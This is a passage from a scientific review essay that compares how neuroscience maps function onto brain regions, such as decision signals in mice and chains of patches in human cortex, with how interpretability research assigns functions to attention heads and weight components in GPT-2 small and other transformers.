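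The position of the patch had the most restricted representation of the four variables. Only 0.5% of neurons distinguished left from right in the first 100 milliseconds, and even in visual cortex the share was at most about 10%, perhaps because many neurons there respond to other parts of the scene. But the signal also appeared outside visual areas, in auditory cortex and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. The earliest responses were more local, arising in the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, in V1 after 42, and in two neighbouring visual areas after 57 and 78. Several midbrain and hindbrain regions followed at 100 to 120 milliseconds.

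The widespread signals may simply reflect movement or its effects. When the mice received water, activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second, in step with licking, so much of the "feedback" signal may reflect tongue movement. Movement might also change the general state of the brain, for example through arousal. These explanations are less convincing for choice, because the analysis stopped before the wheel moved and compared left choices with right ones.

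A region can also carry a signal without being necessary for the behaviour. Meshulam and colleagues cite experiments in which silencing regions that seemed to take part in a decision had little effect on what the animals did. They acknowledge that their data cannot show whether different brain systems make their own contributions to a decision. Yet they write that the data rule out a model in which only a few systems serve a given behaviour. That claim seems too strong, because some regions with choice signals may not influence the choice.

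The brain-wide map tests whether a function is confined to one region, and the choice signal clearly is not. But each area might still contribute a different step, as with economic choice in the prefrontal cortex. The map does not test where the borders lie, because the researchers assigned every neuron to a region of a standard mouse atlas before they began.

Results from other experiments in mice differ on how widely such signals spread. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) trained mice to report changes in an ambiguous visual stimulus. After training, small groups of neurons in most brain areas accumulated evidence for the decision. But in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) had mice tell tones apart, and could selectively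 decode the sound from the auditory cortex and the choice from the secondary motor cortex.

The studies used different tasks and methods, so their results may not conflict. Even in the brain-wide map, "widespread" can mean that a few neurons in every hundred carry a signal, and a signal that is sparse in most regions can still be much stronger in one.

### The interrupted map of the body

In the 1930s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleagues began to map the human motor cortex by stimulating it electrically during operations. Textbooks still show the result as a homunculus, a continuous figure of the body stretched along the cortex from foot to face. Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, found that three regions of the somato-cognitive action network interrupt this map.

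They scanned seven adults at rest for between 3 and 30 hours each, far longer than usual, and mapped the functional connectivity of each point down the strip. The foot, hand and mouth regions were strongly connected mainly to their counterparts on the other side of the brain and to the touch cortex just behind them. The regions in between were strongly connected to one another and to a network that helps to plan and control actions.

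Besides functional connectivity, the case rests on cortical thickness and on brain activity during movement tasks. In every participant, the cortex was thinner in the in-between regions than in the foot, hand and mouth regions. Two people also made 25 different movements in the scanner. Moving a hand or foot activated only the region for that body part, whereas tensing the abdomen activated several of the in-between regions together. Those regions were more active while a person planned a movement than while they carried it out. Sadiq and Waugh (2026), in *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, similarly found that activity was 3.4 times greater at the cue than during the movement.

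Intervention also provides some evidence. Gordon and colleagues reanalysed a large set of stimulation results from patients and found one spot on the strip where stimulation had never produced a movement in anyone. That spot matched the middle of the three regions.

Area 4 therefore contains at least two systems, and a researcher who treats it as a single motor region will miss one of them. Brodmann's principle of dividing the cortex by its anatomy may still be sound, because the in-between regions differ from their neighbours in thickness and, to some extent, in the insulation around their nerve fibres. A better anatomical map might separate them.

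### Patches and chains

The same research group then looked for similar patterns across the whole cortex. Gordon and colleagues' April 2026 preprint draws on 160.8 hours of scans from 48 people. The main results come from 27 adults, and the others were eight newborns, one infant and twelve children. The researchers found that much of the association cortex consists of small patches that link into chains, with patches of other chains in between. They had expected a closer match with cell structure.

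A typical adult had about 137 chains of three or four patches each. The average patch covered 176 square millimetres, roughly a square 13 millimetres on a side, though sizes varied widely. Patches in a chain were about 39 millimetres apart along the surface of the cortex.

To measure how common chains were, the researchers gave every point on the cortex a catenation score. From each point, they drew straight lines outwards along the cortical surface, 5 degrees apart and 60 millimetres long, and measured how strongly each place along a line was connected to the starting point. If the starting point belongs to a chain, the connection should be strong nearby, then weak, then strong again at the next patch.

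The method therefore compares each line with a set of templates that have two humps, one at the starting point and one 30 to 60 millimetres away. This gives many correlations for each point. The highest proved unstable, so the researchers used the 90th percentile as the score.

Smooth, random data can also contain two humps by accident. To check for this, the team scrambled each person's data to destroy any real connections, smoothed it as before, recalculated the scores, and tested the real scores against the scrambled ones. The method is still biased, because it looks for pairs of patches in a straight line. A third patch on the same line makes the match worse, although the researchers say this is uncommon. The score also describes only the shape of the connections, not what the patches do.

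To test whether the chains correspond to functions, the team used scans of eight people who had looked at pictures of faces and other things. In seven of them, a patch in the temporal lobe that responded to faces had stronger connections to the other face patches than expected by chance. Chains also matched the places that responded to objects, scenes and pain. This is good evidence that some chains correspond to real functions, but most chains are in the frontal lobes, where researchers know much less about what each chain does.

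Catenation was higher in the frontal lobe than in any other lobe in all 27 adults. To replicate the result, the researchers calculated catenation scores for 1,015 adults in the Human Connectome Project and 3,928 children in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study. The average maps for these two groups correlated with the original map at 0.83 and 0.78, respectively. This confirms where chains are common, but not the individual chains, which vary from person to person.

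### Why averages hide the chains

Most brain-scanning studies average data across their participants. The patches are small and lie in slightly different places in different people, so averaging blurs a row of distinct patches into one broad, smooth region about the size of a traditional area. This hides nearly all the chains and can make function appear to match the traditional areas better than it does in any one person.

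The large replication avoided this by scoring each person first and averaging only the scores. Two people with patches in different places can both have a high score in the same part of the frontal lobe. The somato-cognitive action network is an exception, because it shows up even in averages of thousands of people. But Gordon and colleagues found in 2023 that it emerged clearly only when they kept just the strongest connections, and that it was much easier to recognise after they had seen it in individuals.

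The anatomical map is also an average. Gordon and colleagues couldn't stain the brain cells of living volunteers, so they compared each person's chains with an existing map of 140 cytoarchitectonic areas, which covers 77% of the cortex. Some patches that seem to cross a border on the map may lie entirely on one side of that border in the person's own brain.

Even so, the comparison showed that in 79% of chains, every patch lay in a different anatomical area. This was more than the researchers found when they rotated the map of areas to random positions, although the patches are so far apart that many chains would cross borders wherever the borders were. But individual patches fitted inside single areas better than chance, with an average of 64.5% of each patch in one area.

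Gordon and colleagues suggest that both the areas and the patches inside them matter. In their account, each area carries out one type of operation, for which its cells are well suited, and its patches apply that operation to different kinds of information. Patches in different areas that handle the same kind of information, such as faces, form a chain that puts it through a series of operations. The researchers compare this to a factory where two assembly lines share the same machinery but make different products.

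This is close to Van Essen and Glasser's claim that each area has its own computations, and it fits awkwardly with the preprint's heading "Human cortex is functionally organized by chains, not areas". It is also still mostly a hypothesis, because nobody has identified the operation that each patch performs. The scans show only that the patches are active together and that, in some chains, the slow signals follow a consistent order.

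### Where the old borders hold

The chains are largely absent from primary cortex. Patches were about ten times denser in the frontal lobes than in primary areas, and the networks for vision, hearing and movement of the foot, hand and mouth all had low catenation scores. Gordon and colleagues think a primary area may handle a single stream of information, which would not need to be divided among several chains. If so, a border based on how cells are arranged will be a much better guide to function in V1 than in the prefrontal cortex.

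The contrast has exceptions. Area 4 is primary cortex, yet the somato-cognitive action network divides it. Some association regions, including the angular gyrus in the parietal lobe, have few chains. The method also looks for patches several centimetres apart, whereas earlier studies had found linked structures less than a millimetre across in early visual cortex, such as those for colour and motion. So V1 may be divided too, at a scale too fine for these scans to show.

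The newborns had no detectable chains; these begin to appear in the first year and look almost adult by age nine. Gordon and colleagues suggest that connections may match cell structure more closely in newborns than in adults, because experience has not yet divided the areas. If so, an anatomical border could be a fairly good guide to function early in life and become a worse one as a child learns.

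The proposed replacements for areas are still places on the cortex. A patch has a position, a size and an edge. The edge can be sharp, with neighbouring points showing quite different or even opposite patterns of connection. Le Merre and colleagues likewise replace the anatomical subregions with modules that they can outline on a map. A chain is less compact than an area, but it still doesn't spread a function evenly over the brain. Doctors can also target these locations. Gordon and colleagues cite work in which treatments that normalised the connections of the somato-cognitive action network improved the symptoms of Parkinson's disease.

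Constable's objection is more radical and applies to patches as much as to areas. When researchers draw functional regions from scans made during different tasks, the borders move, and they move so consistently that a model can predict from them which task a person was doing. Constable concludes that no single atlas can define a functional region. Gordon and colleagues have a partial answer, because their chains reappeared when they split each person's data into quarters, and some chains matched activity during tasks. But they mapped the adults' chains at rest, so the edges of the patches might still shift during a task.

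## Attention heads with several functions in the indirect-object circuit

Constable reports that the borders of functional brain regions shift with the task. An attention head's borders are fixed, but the name researchers give it can depend heavily on the task they studied. The best-known names come from a circuit in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. As far as they knew, nobody had explained a complete behaviour of a language model in as much detail.

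### Working back from the answer

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the margin, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average margin was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

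A person could solve the task by listing the names (Mary, John, John), crossing out the repeated name and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 heads, in seven classes, carry out roughly these steps. They found the heads mainly by path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, then replaced one head's output with its output from the copy, but only along a chosen route, such as the direct route to the final scores. If the margin fell sharply, the model had been relying on that route.

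Wang and colleagues worked back from the final scores and found three heads that strongly raised the margin, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. On average, these *name movers* gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that these heads copy names in general, they multiplied the vectors for many names by each head's OV matrix and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower their scores. Wang and colleagues called them *negative name movers* and guessed that they stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

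The next step was to find out what directs the name movers to Mary. Patching the routes that determine where they attend picked out four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject). Without the normal output of these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pass on two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. The team reversed each signal in turn and found that the margin was roughly

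margin ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where a signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when reversed. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured margin was −3.16.

Earlier heads supply these signals. Three *duplicate token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first. Four *induction heads* attend to the word after the first "John", using the two-step mechanism of the "Aunt Sally" example, and two *previous token heads* perform the first step. The researchers identified these classes by patching routes into the heads they had already found and checking where the new heads attended. They found the last eight heads, the *backup name movers*, only when they removed the name movers.

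### What the circuit explained

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit was faithful by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three different names. The margin was still 3.10, or 87% of the original, but they had left all the MLP blocks running. When they replaced every MLP block after the first, the margin fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot do the task alone.

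They also tested whether the circuit was complete. If it contains everything the model uses, removing a given set of heads should hurt the circuit and the full model equally. This was roughly true for random sets and for whole classes. But when they searched for the sets that gave the largest difference, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain why they mattered. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful and had a similarly large worst-case difference. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found all the important parts.

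Still, the account led to correct predictions. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence and 0.4% when it mentioned John instead. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. Reversing the position and name signals is more impressive, because it required knowing which four heads to change.

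Some of the labels also apply beyond this task. Heads 5.5 and 6.9, two of the induction heads, also behaved as induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Researchers still use the circuit as a reference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly so that new findings could be compared with existing ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

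### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues had removed all three name movers at once to check for similar heads they had missed. The margin fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They chose eight of these as backup name movers, using a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Four behave much like name movers, but two copy both names equally, one favours the wrong name, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. After the removal, head 10.7, normally a negative name mover, began to support the right answer.

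In the version of the test that Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran for *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the name movers reduced a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Someone who ablated one head at a time would underestimate the importance of both the name movers and the backups, which do little while the name movers are intact.

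More careful measurement of the intact model might not reveal backup heads. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like a useless head on every measure of that head alone, including its activity and the effect of ablating it. They instead ablate each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for the damage they did, did not reveal the backups.

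Unlike a patient's brain after a stroke, the model learns nothing between the damage and the test, so its weights must already contain whatever makes the compensation possible. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random and so might encourage it to develop backups. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole attention layers in models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), then measured it on a million tokens of ordinary text in another model, Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers showed it, but the repair was incomplete.

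GPT-2 small seems to compensate for missing name movers through at least two mechanisms. McDougall and colleagues, in *Copy Suppression* (2023), found that negative heads suppress a token the model is already about to predict. Without the name movers, "Mary" is a weaker prediction, so these heads attend to it less and suppress it less. The backup heads instead attend to the name more and copy it.

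Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating parts do not switch on at all. They vary the strength of the signal from an important part gradually instead of deleting it, and fit a straight line to the contribution of each later part:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it points to the opposite answer. Suppose a part has an own value of 1 and a slope γ of −2. It contributes −1 when the signal is normal and +1 when the signal is absent, so it appears to compensate for the loss even though it follows the same rule in both cases. On a true-or-false task in four larger models, 68 of 81 later directions had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads testable with this method followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

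If this is right, "backup" is a misleading name for those seven heads, because they follow the same rule before and after the ablation and only their input changes. The other three heads need another explanation. Either way, heads other than the three name movers also copy names. This counts against treating those three as the whole mechanism, but each head could still have just one function.

### Heads with unrelated functions

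Ablation is also a poor way to count a head's functions. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, ablating a head with several functions disrupts all of them, which shows that the head matters but not what it does. The review cites a head that Janiak and colleagues found in a four-layer transformer in 2023. On computer code, this head sometimes acted as an induction head, sometimes acted as a previous-token head, and sometimes attended from an indented line to an earlier line with a deeper indent. Diverting its attention at the relevant token cut the share of correct predictions from 93% to 25% on an induction test, from 100% to 4% on an indentation test, and from 100% to 80% on a previous-token test.

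Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for heads with several functions throughout GPT-2 small. For each layer, they joined the outputs of all 12 heads into one vector and trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild it from a few features. Each feature's direction therefore consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the relative length of a slice indicates how much of the feature that head writes. A feature can therefore belong to several heads.

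The team then examined the ten features most closely tied to each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so the team estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic. Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, and the estimate would fall to 85% if those heads were counted as having a single function. The figure also depends on how broadly one describes a function. All ten features of head 5.10 concerned the topic or context of the text, but the annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that someone else might call it a general "context" head.

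Their evidence for head 10.2 is stronger because it does not rely on the autoencoder. The features suggested that this head copies digits from earlier in a text and also helps to complete web addresses. The team built a test for each function, and on both tests ablating head 10.2 reduced performance more than ablating any other head in its layer. Wang and colleagues had labelled the same head a backup name mover, based on what they saw on sentences about Mary and John. The other two functions could not have been inferred from that label.

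Kissane and colleagues also used the autoencoders to correct the account of the circuit. Wang and colleagues knew which heads carried the position signal but not exactly what it encoded, and they expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John". Kissane and colleagues found features that instead track whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". To test this, they replaced the output of the two layers with induction heads, using output from sentences that had different names and extra filler text but kept the order around "and". This preserved 93% of the margin, measured against deleting that output. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. However, the team could not redescribe the whole circuit in terms of features, because the autoencoders reconstructed the later layers poorly on this task, and those layers contain the S-inhibition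 heads and name movers.

Larger models have polysemantic heads too. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied because it helps measure the width of a line of text. The head also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers examined.

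Another head in the same model had seemed to be for answering multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it appeared to have the much more general function of finding and copying content that the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has only one function. A label based on a narrow task can therefore be too narrow even if the head is not polysemantic.

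*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports on transformers trained on artificial sequences that required several independent calculations, so the researchers knew in advance how the task divided. Some heads specialised in one calculation, but others contributed to several, and sometimes several heads shared a single calculation. Even when a task divides cleanly, training need not divide it among the heads in the same way.

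### Splitting head 9.6 into directions

If a head has several functions, researchers might be able to separate them inside its weights. In *Beyond Components*, the November 2025 study that reported subfunctions within the name movers, Ahmad and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing any matrix as a sum of very simple ones. For a head's QK matrix, and ignoring the usual scaling, it rewrites the relevance of position j to position i as

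score = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

A head in GPT-2 small works in 64 dimensions, so its QK matrix splits into 64 terms, or singular directions. Each term responds to one pattern, uₖ, at the position doing the reading and another, vₖ, at the position it might read from. The singular value σₖ sets the term's weight. The uₖ are at right angles to one another, and so are the vₖ.

The researchers did this for the QK and OV matrices of every head and for both matrices of every MLP block, after folding in the constant terms known as biases. They gave each direction a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its contribution. Then they kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the masks, to minimise

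difference from the full model's predictions + β × sum of the masks

where β sets how strongly the training favours small masks. When a mask was low, an OV or MLP direction received its input from an altered sentence instead of the real one, while a QK direction simply shrank. The masks that stayed high should mark the directions that the task needs.

On the indirect-object task, about 9% of the directions reproduced much of the model's behaviour. Accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, and the predictions differed from the full model's by a KL divergence of 0.21. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", about 3% of the directions gave 75% accuracy, compared with 77% for the full model. The result was less convincing on a task of completing a year with a later one, where the exact-match score was only 0.33. High mask values were concentrated in heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified.

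Ahmad and colleagues then looked closely at three QK directions in head 9.6, numbered by the size of their singular values:

| Direction | Mask | Proposed function | Typical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | Detects the start of the text | First token 20 to 25 times higher than later ones |
| 7 | 0.64 | Separates names from actions | Names +3.52 on average, action words −4.44 |
| 28 | 0.97 | Picks out names | "Kevin" 5.22 at first mention and 2.07 at the second, "the" 0.50 |

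The other two name movers contain similar directions. In head 9.9, direction 16 scores the second mention of a name 2.31 points lower than the first, which resembles what the S-inhibition heads do. In head 10.0, direction 20 favours the indirect object in 54% to 59% of cases, which is only slightly above chance if the alternative is the other name.

These results show that head 9.6 combines several attention patterns, but not that it has several unrelated functions. All three directions in the table come from the QK matrix, so they help to determine where the head attends, not what it writes. A head must attend to names in order to copy them, and directions 7 and 28 could both be part of that one function. Direction 7 also barely separates the names. In a sentence where the right answer is "Jerry", "Jerry" scores 2.87 and "Mary" scores 2.78. The label for direction 28 is only approximate,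 since the word "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than the second mention of "Kevin".

### Are the directions the network's own?

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, even one filled with random numbers, so finding 64 directions in a head does not show what functions it has. The directions must also be at right angles to each other, although the network's features need not be. For the pentagon of features in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the decomposition would return only two directions, each a mixture of several features. Because the pentagon is regular, the two singular values are equal, and any other pair of directions at right angles would be equally valid.

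There are also reasons to take the singular directions seriously. When the singular values differ, the decomposition of a matrix is unique apart from signs. It depends only on the whole QK or OV product, which determines what the head does, and not on arbitrary coordinates in the head's working space. Ahmad and colleagues report that their trained masks reproduced the model much better than keeping the largest directions or choosing directions at random, which suggests that it matters which singular directions are kept. A stronger control would rotate each head's directions at random and train masks on the rotated set. If those masks worked equally well, there would be no more reason to regard the singular directions as the network's own than the rotated ones.

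Luger and colleagues argue that a head can need many directions even for a single function, such as copying whatever token it attends to, because different tokens have different vectors. Splitting that head into simple pieces would make one function look like many. They would prefer to split a polysemantic head into a few complete heads, each with one behaviour, and check that the new heads together reproduce the original. They leave this to future work.

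Intervention could also help to settle the question, but Ahmad and colleagues intervened on directions only in the pronoun task. They took OV directions associated with "he" or "she" and replaced their activity with its average for the opposite pronoun. At normal strength, this changed 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he". To reverse all the predictions, the researchers had to amplify the change, by a factor of five in the harder case. They also added the change directly to the final residual stream. A large enough change towards "she" there will favour "she" whether or not the model normally uses that direction, so the results at normal strength are better evidence.

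Ahmad and colleagues did not change direction 7 or 28 in head 9.6 to test the effect on the model's prediction of "Mary". They acknowledge that they have not established the causal role of each direction, and that treating each matrix separately may hide effects that depend on several parts. Their method also leaves any function shared by several heads divided among those heads.

The later work on compensation did intervene on individual directions, and Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu found the same straight-line rule in MLP neurons, neurons in the OV part of heads, and singular directions. Singular directions are therefore useful for predicting the effects of an intervention, but this result is no reason to prefer them to the other ways of dividing the same weights.

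## Previous-token attention spread over several heads

Splitting a head into directions cannot recover a function that several heads share. Attention to the previous token is a good case to examine because researchers usually assign it to particular heads. A previous token head attends from each position to the token just before it and copies information forward from that token. Elhage and colleagues described its part in induction in 2021. In the "Aunt Sally" example, it records that "Aunt" came before "Sally", and an induction head in a later layer uses that record.

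Researchers usually find previous-token heads by running a model on many texts, averaging how much attention each head gives to the position one step back, and labeling the heads with the highest averages. This is a sensible way to find the strongest head, but it cannot show whether that head performs the function alone.

### Why one head may not be enough

A head's width limits how much it can copy. Whatever W_V removes when it squeezes a vector into the head's working space, W_O cannot restore. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can transmit, and the rank of W_O W_V is at most the width of the head. If several heads give all their attention to the same position j, together they add

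(W_O¹ W_V¹ + W_O² W_V² + …) xⱼ

to the residual stream. The rank of that sum is at most the number of heads times their width, so three heads of width 64 can copy at most 192 independent dimensions. If later layers need an exact copy of a 200-dimensional part of the previous token's vector, at least four heads must attend to that token.

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so one head of width 64 can copy at most a twelfth of them. That may be enough for induction, which only requires a record of which token came before. An approximate copy can also use superposition, so it needs fewer dimensions than an exact one. Because of the limit on head width, a function can need several heads, but only experiments can show whether a particular model uses them.

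If a model divides the copying this way, each of the heads will look like a previous token head. A researcher who studies only one of them will correctly describe where it attends but miss most of what the group copies.

### Attention patterns in superposition

A layer of neurons can represent more features than it has neurons. Researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2023 that a layer of attention might similarly carry out more attention behaviours than it has heads, by spreading each behaviour over several heads and letting the behaviours overlap. This would be harder to detect than shared copying, because no single head would need to have a recognisable pattern.

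Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model of this. The researchers generated five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern and its own rule for what to copy, and trained a model to reproduce their joint output with two heads. The model learned a pair of numbers for each feature, giving that feature's share in each head, and used the same numbers to mix the patterns and the copying rules. If mₖ is the pair for feature k, multiplying out the sums gives

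output = Σₖ Σₗ (mₖ · mₗ) × (pattern k with copying rule l)

before a final step that sets negative values to zero. The terms in which k and l are the same are the ones the model should produce. In the others, the model looks where one feature attends and copies what a different feature should copy. These unwanted terms vanish if the pairs are at right angles, but a plane has room for only two such directions. The trained model arranged its five pairs in a geometry that strongly resembled the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

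This happened only when the copying rules were sparse, with most entries equal to zero. The toy model was also given the five attention patterns and only had to mix them, whereas a real head must calculate its own pattern and pass the scores through a softmax. The experiment shows how two heads could hold five behaviours but gives little reason to expect that real heads do.

Other researchers have had trouble finding a real example of superposition. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Anthropic's researchers later decided that their first toy example was not quite superposition. The paper's project began as a search for a real case in how language models recall facts. It notes that many heads often seem to do the same thing on some narrow range of text, but leaves finding an example to future work.

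*An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* examines small models in which heads divide the work differently. Each head tends to give nearly all its attention to whichever token in the text is highest in that head's ranking. In models with two heads, the rankings are reversed, so when a text contains two important tokens, each head attends to a different one. Someone who studied only one head could find its ranking but would not learn why it ranks tokens in that order.

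### Splitting the weights instead of the heads

A method that starts from whole heads cannot establish how many heads a function needs. Apollo Research (2025) introduced a method that instead splits the network's weights into components, which need not match any neuron, head or layer. They give the example that a network might store the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers.

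Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed this idea far enough to apply it to a complete, though small, language model. They write each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a parameter subcomponent, a matrix of rank one. It multiplies u_c by the dot product of v_c and the incoming vector. The remainder, Δ, makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix, and training keeps it small. Unlike singular directions, the subcomponents need not be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent features in superposition.

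Many sets of rank-one pieces add up to the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. It mainly assumes that a network uses only a small part of its weights on any one input. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the work took place, uses the fact that Paris is the capital of France as an example. Removing the weights that store this fact should not change the prediction on a text unrelated to Paris.

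A second network therefore estimates, for every subcomponent at every token position, an importance g between 0 and 1. The researchers then scale each subcomponent by

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can be at any strength, and the model's predictions should stay nearly the same whatever that strength is. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the second network together. It penalises changes in the predictions, high importances, and subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

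If the values of r were always zero, the method would only check that the model still works when all the unimportant pieces are removed at once. Two pieces that cancel each other would pass that check, although removing just one would change the prediction. A decomposition that amounts to a lookup table, with a separate piece for each training text and all other pieces labelled unimportant for that text, would also pass. Bushnaq and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that the unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. Since nobody can test every combination, they sample some at random and use an optimiser to search for the ones that do the most damage.

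Searching for damaging combinations of subcomponents greatly changes how many are needed to explain a prediction. On the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Without this search, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest subcomponents that could make the prediction and found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. But when the optimiser was free to choose the strengths of all the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand the search had 150 subcomponents and kept the probability at 0.443. The six are enough to produce "her", but they leave out most of what the model relies on to avoid producing other words. The researchers suspect that many published circuits have the same problem.

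### Two subcomponents behind the previous token head

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six attention heads of width 128. The researchers decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average token position needed 205 of them.

Several heads in the second layer attend substantially to the previous token. L1H1 looks like a textbook previous-token head because it gives that token about 60% of its attention, more than any other head does. But labelling only L1H1 leaves out the other heads that also attend there.

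The matrix that produces queries (the reading side of attention) is really six matrices stacked together, one per head, and the same is true for keys (the side that other positions read). Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed each stack as a whole. A query subcomponent therefore has one reading direction, v, and six writing directions, one for each head. The score between positions i and j in head h becomes

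score = Σ_c Σ_c′ (xᵢ · v_c) (u_cʰ · R u_c′ʰ) (v_c′ · xⱼ)

where c runs over the query subcomponents, c′ over the key subcomponents, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. Only the middle factor differs from head to head. A pair of subcomponents can thus influence all six heads at once, strongly in some and weakly in others.

Nearly every query and key subcomponent in this layer has some weight in every head. That alone is weak evidence of a shared function, since a small weight may have no effect. The researchers therefore examined the largest subcomponent on each side, q:316 for queries and k:329 for keys. The first is important on 96.7% of tokens and the second on 99.8%. Because they are almost always active, they cannot be detecting anything particular in the text. The middle factor, however, varies with distance, from high at short distances to weak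 or negative at longer ones. In effect, the pair gives the heads a standing preference for recent tokens, which is strongest in L1H1 but also appears in other heads.

Ablation supports this account. When the researchers removed q:316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. They also subtracted just the interaction between q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores on individual texts, and attention to recent tokens collapsed across the same heads. These results are strong evidence that the pair controls where several heads attend, but the experiments measured only attention, so they are not direct evidence about what the model predicts.

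It is less clear that the pair is a single mechanism. Suppose five heads had each learned their own preference for recent tokens, and all five happened to read the same nearly constant direction in the residual stream. Stacking five rank-one matrices that share a reading direction gives another rank-one matrix, so the decomposition could store all five preferences in one subcomponent. The penalty on important subcomponents favours that outcome. Ablation could not distinguish this case from a single mechanism, because removing the shared subcomponent would remove all five preferences. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a team member acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all active at every position.

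Whether this counts as one function or five similar ones depends partly on what the heads copy. If they all copied the same information, the extra heads would be spares, rather like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. If they copied different information, together they could transmit more than any one head, as the rank argument suggests.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads read from and write to, leaving out L1H4, which seemed to take little part. They gave more weight to directions in which the data vary, and used random matrices as a baseline. The parts that the heads read from overlapped about as much as the baseline or slightly less, and the parts they write to overlapped about as much or slightly more. They conclude only that this "weakly suggests" that the heads carry different information.

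That caution is right. The result is fairly good evidence that the heads are not copies of one another, because copies would overlap far more than random matrices do. But it is poor evidence that training has divided the stream among the heads because this lets them carry more, since heads that developed without coordination would also overlap about as much as random matrices.

Previous-token attention can carry more than a token's identity. In the sentence about the princess, one of the two main routes to "her" passes through attention in the last layer, which moves the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". The query and key subcomponents involved are important almost everywhere, so the model seems to use general previous-token attention here rather than a special search for female nouns. Removing the output subcomponent on this route changed the model's top prediction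 to "his".

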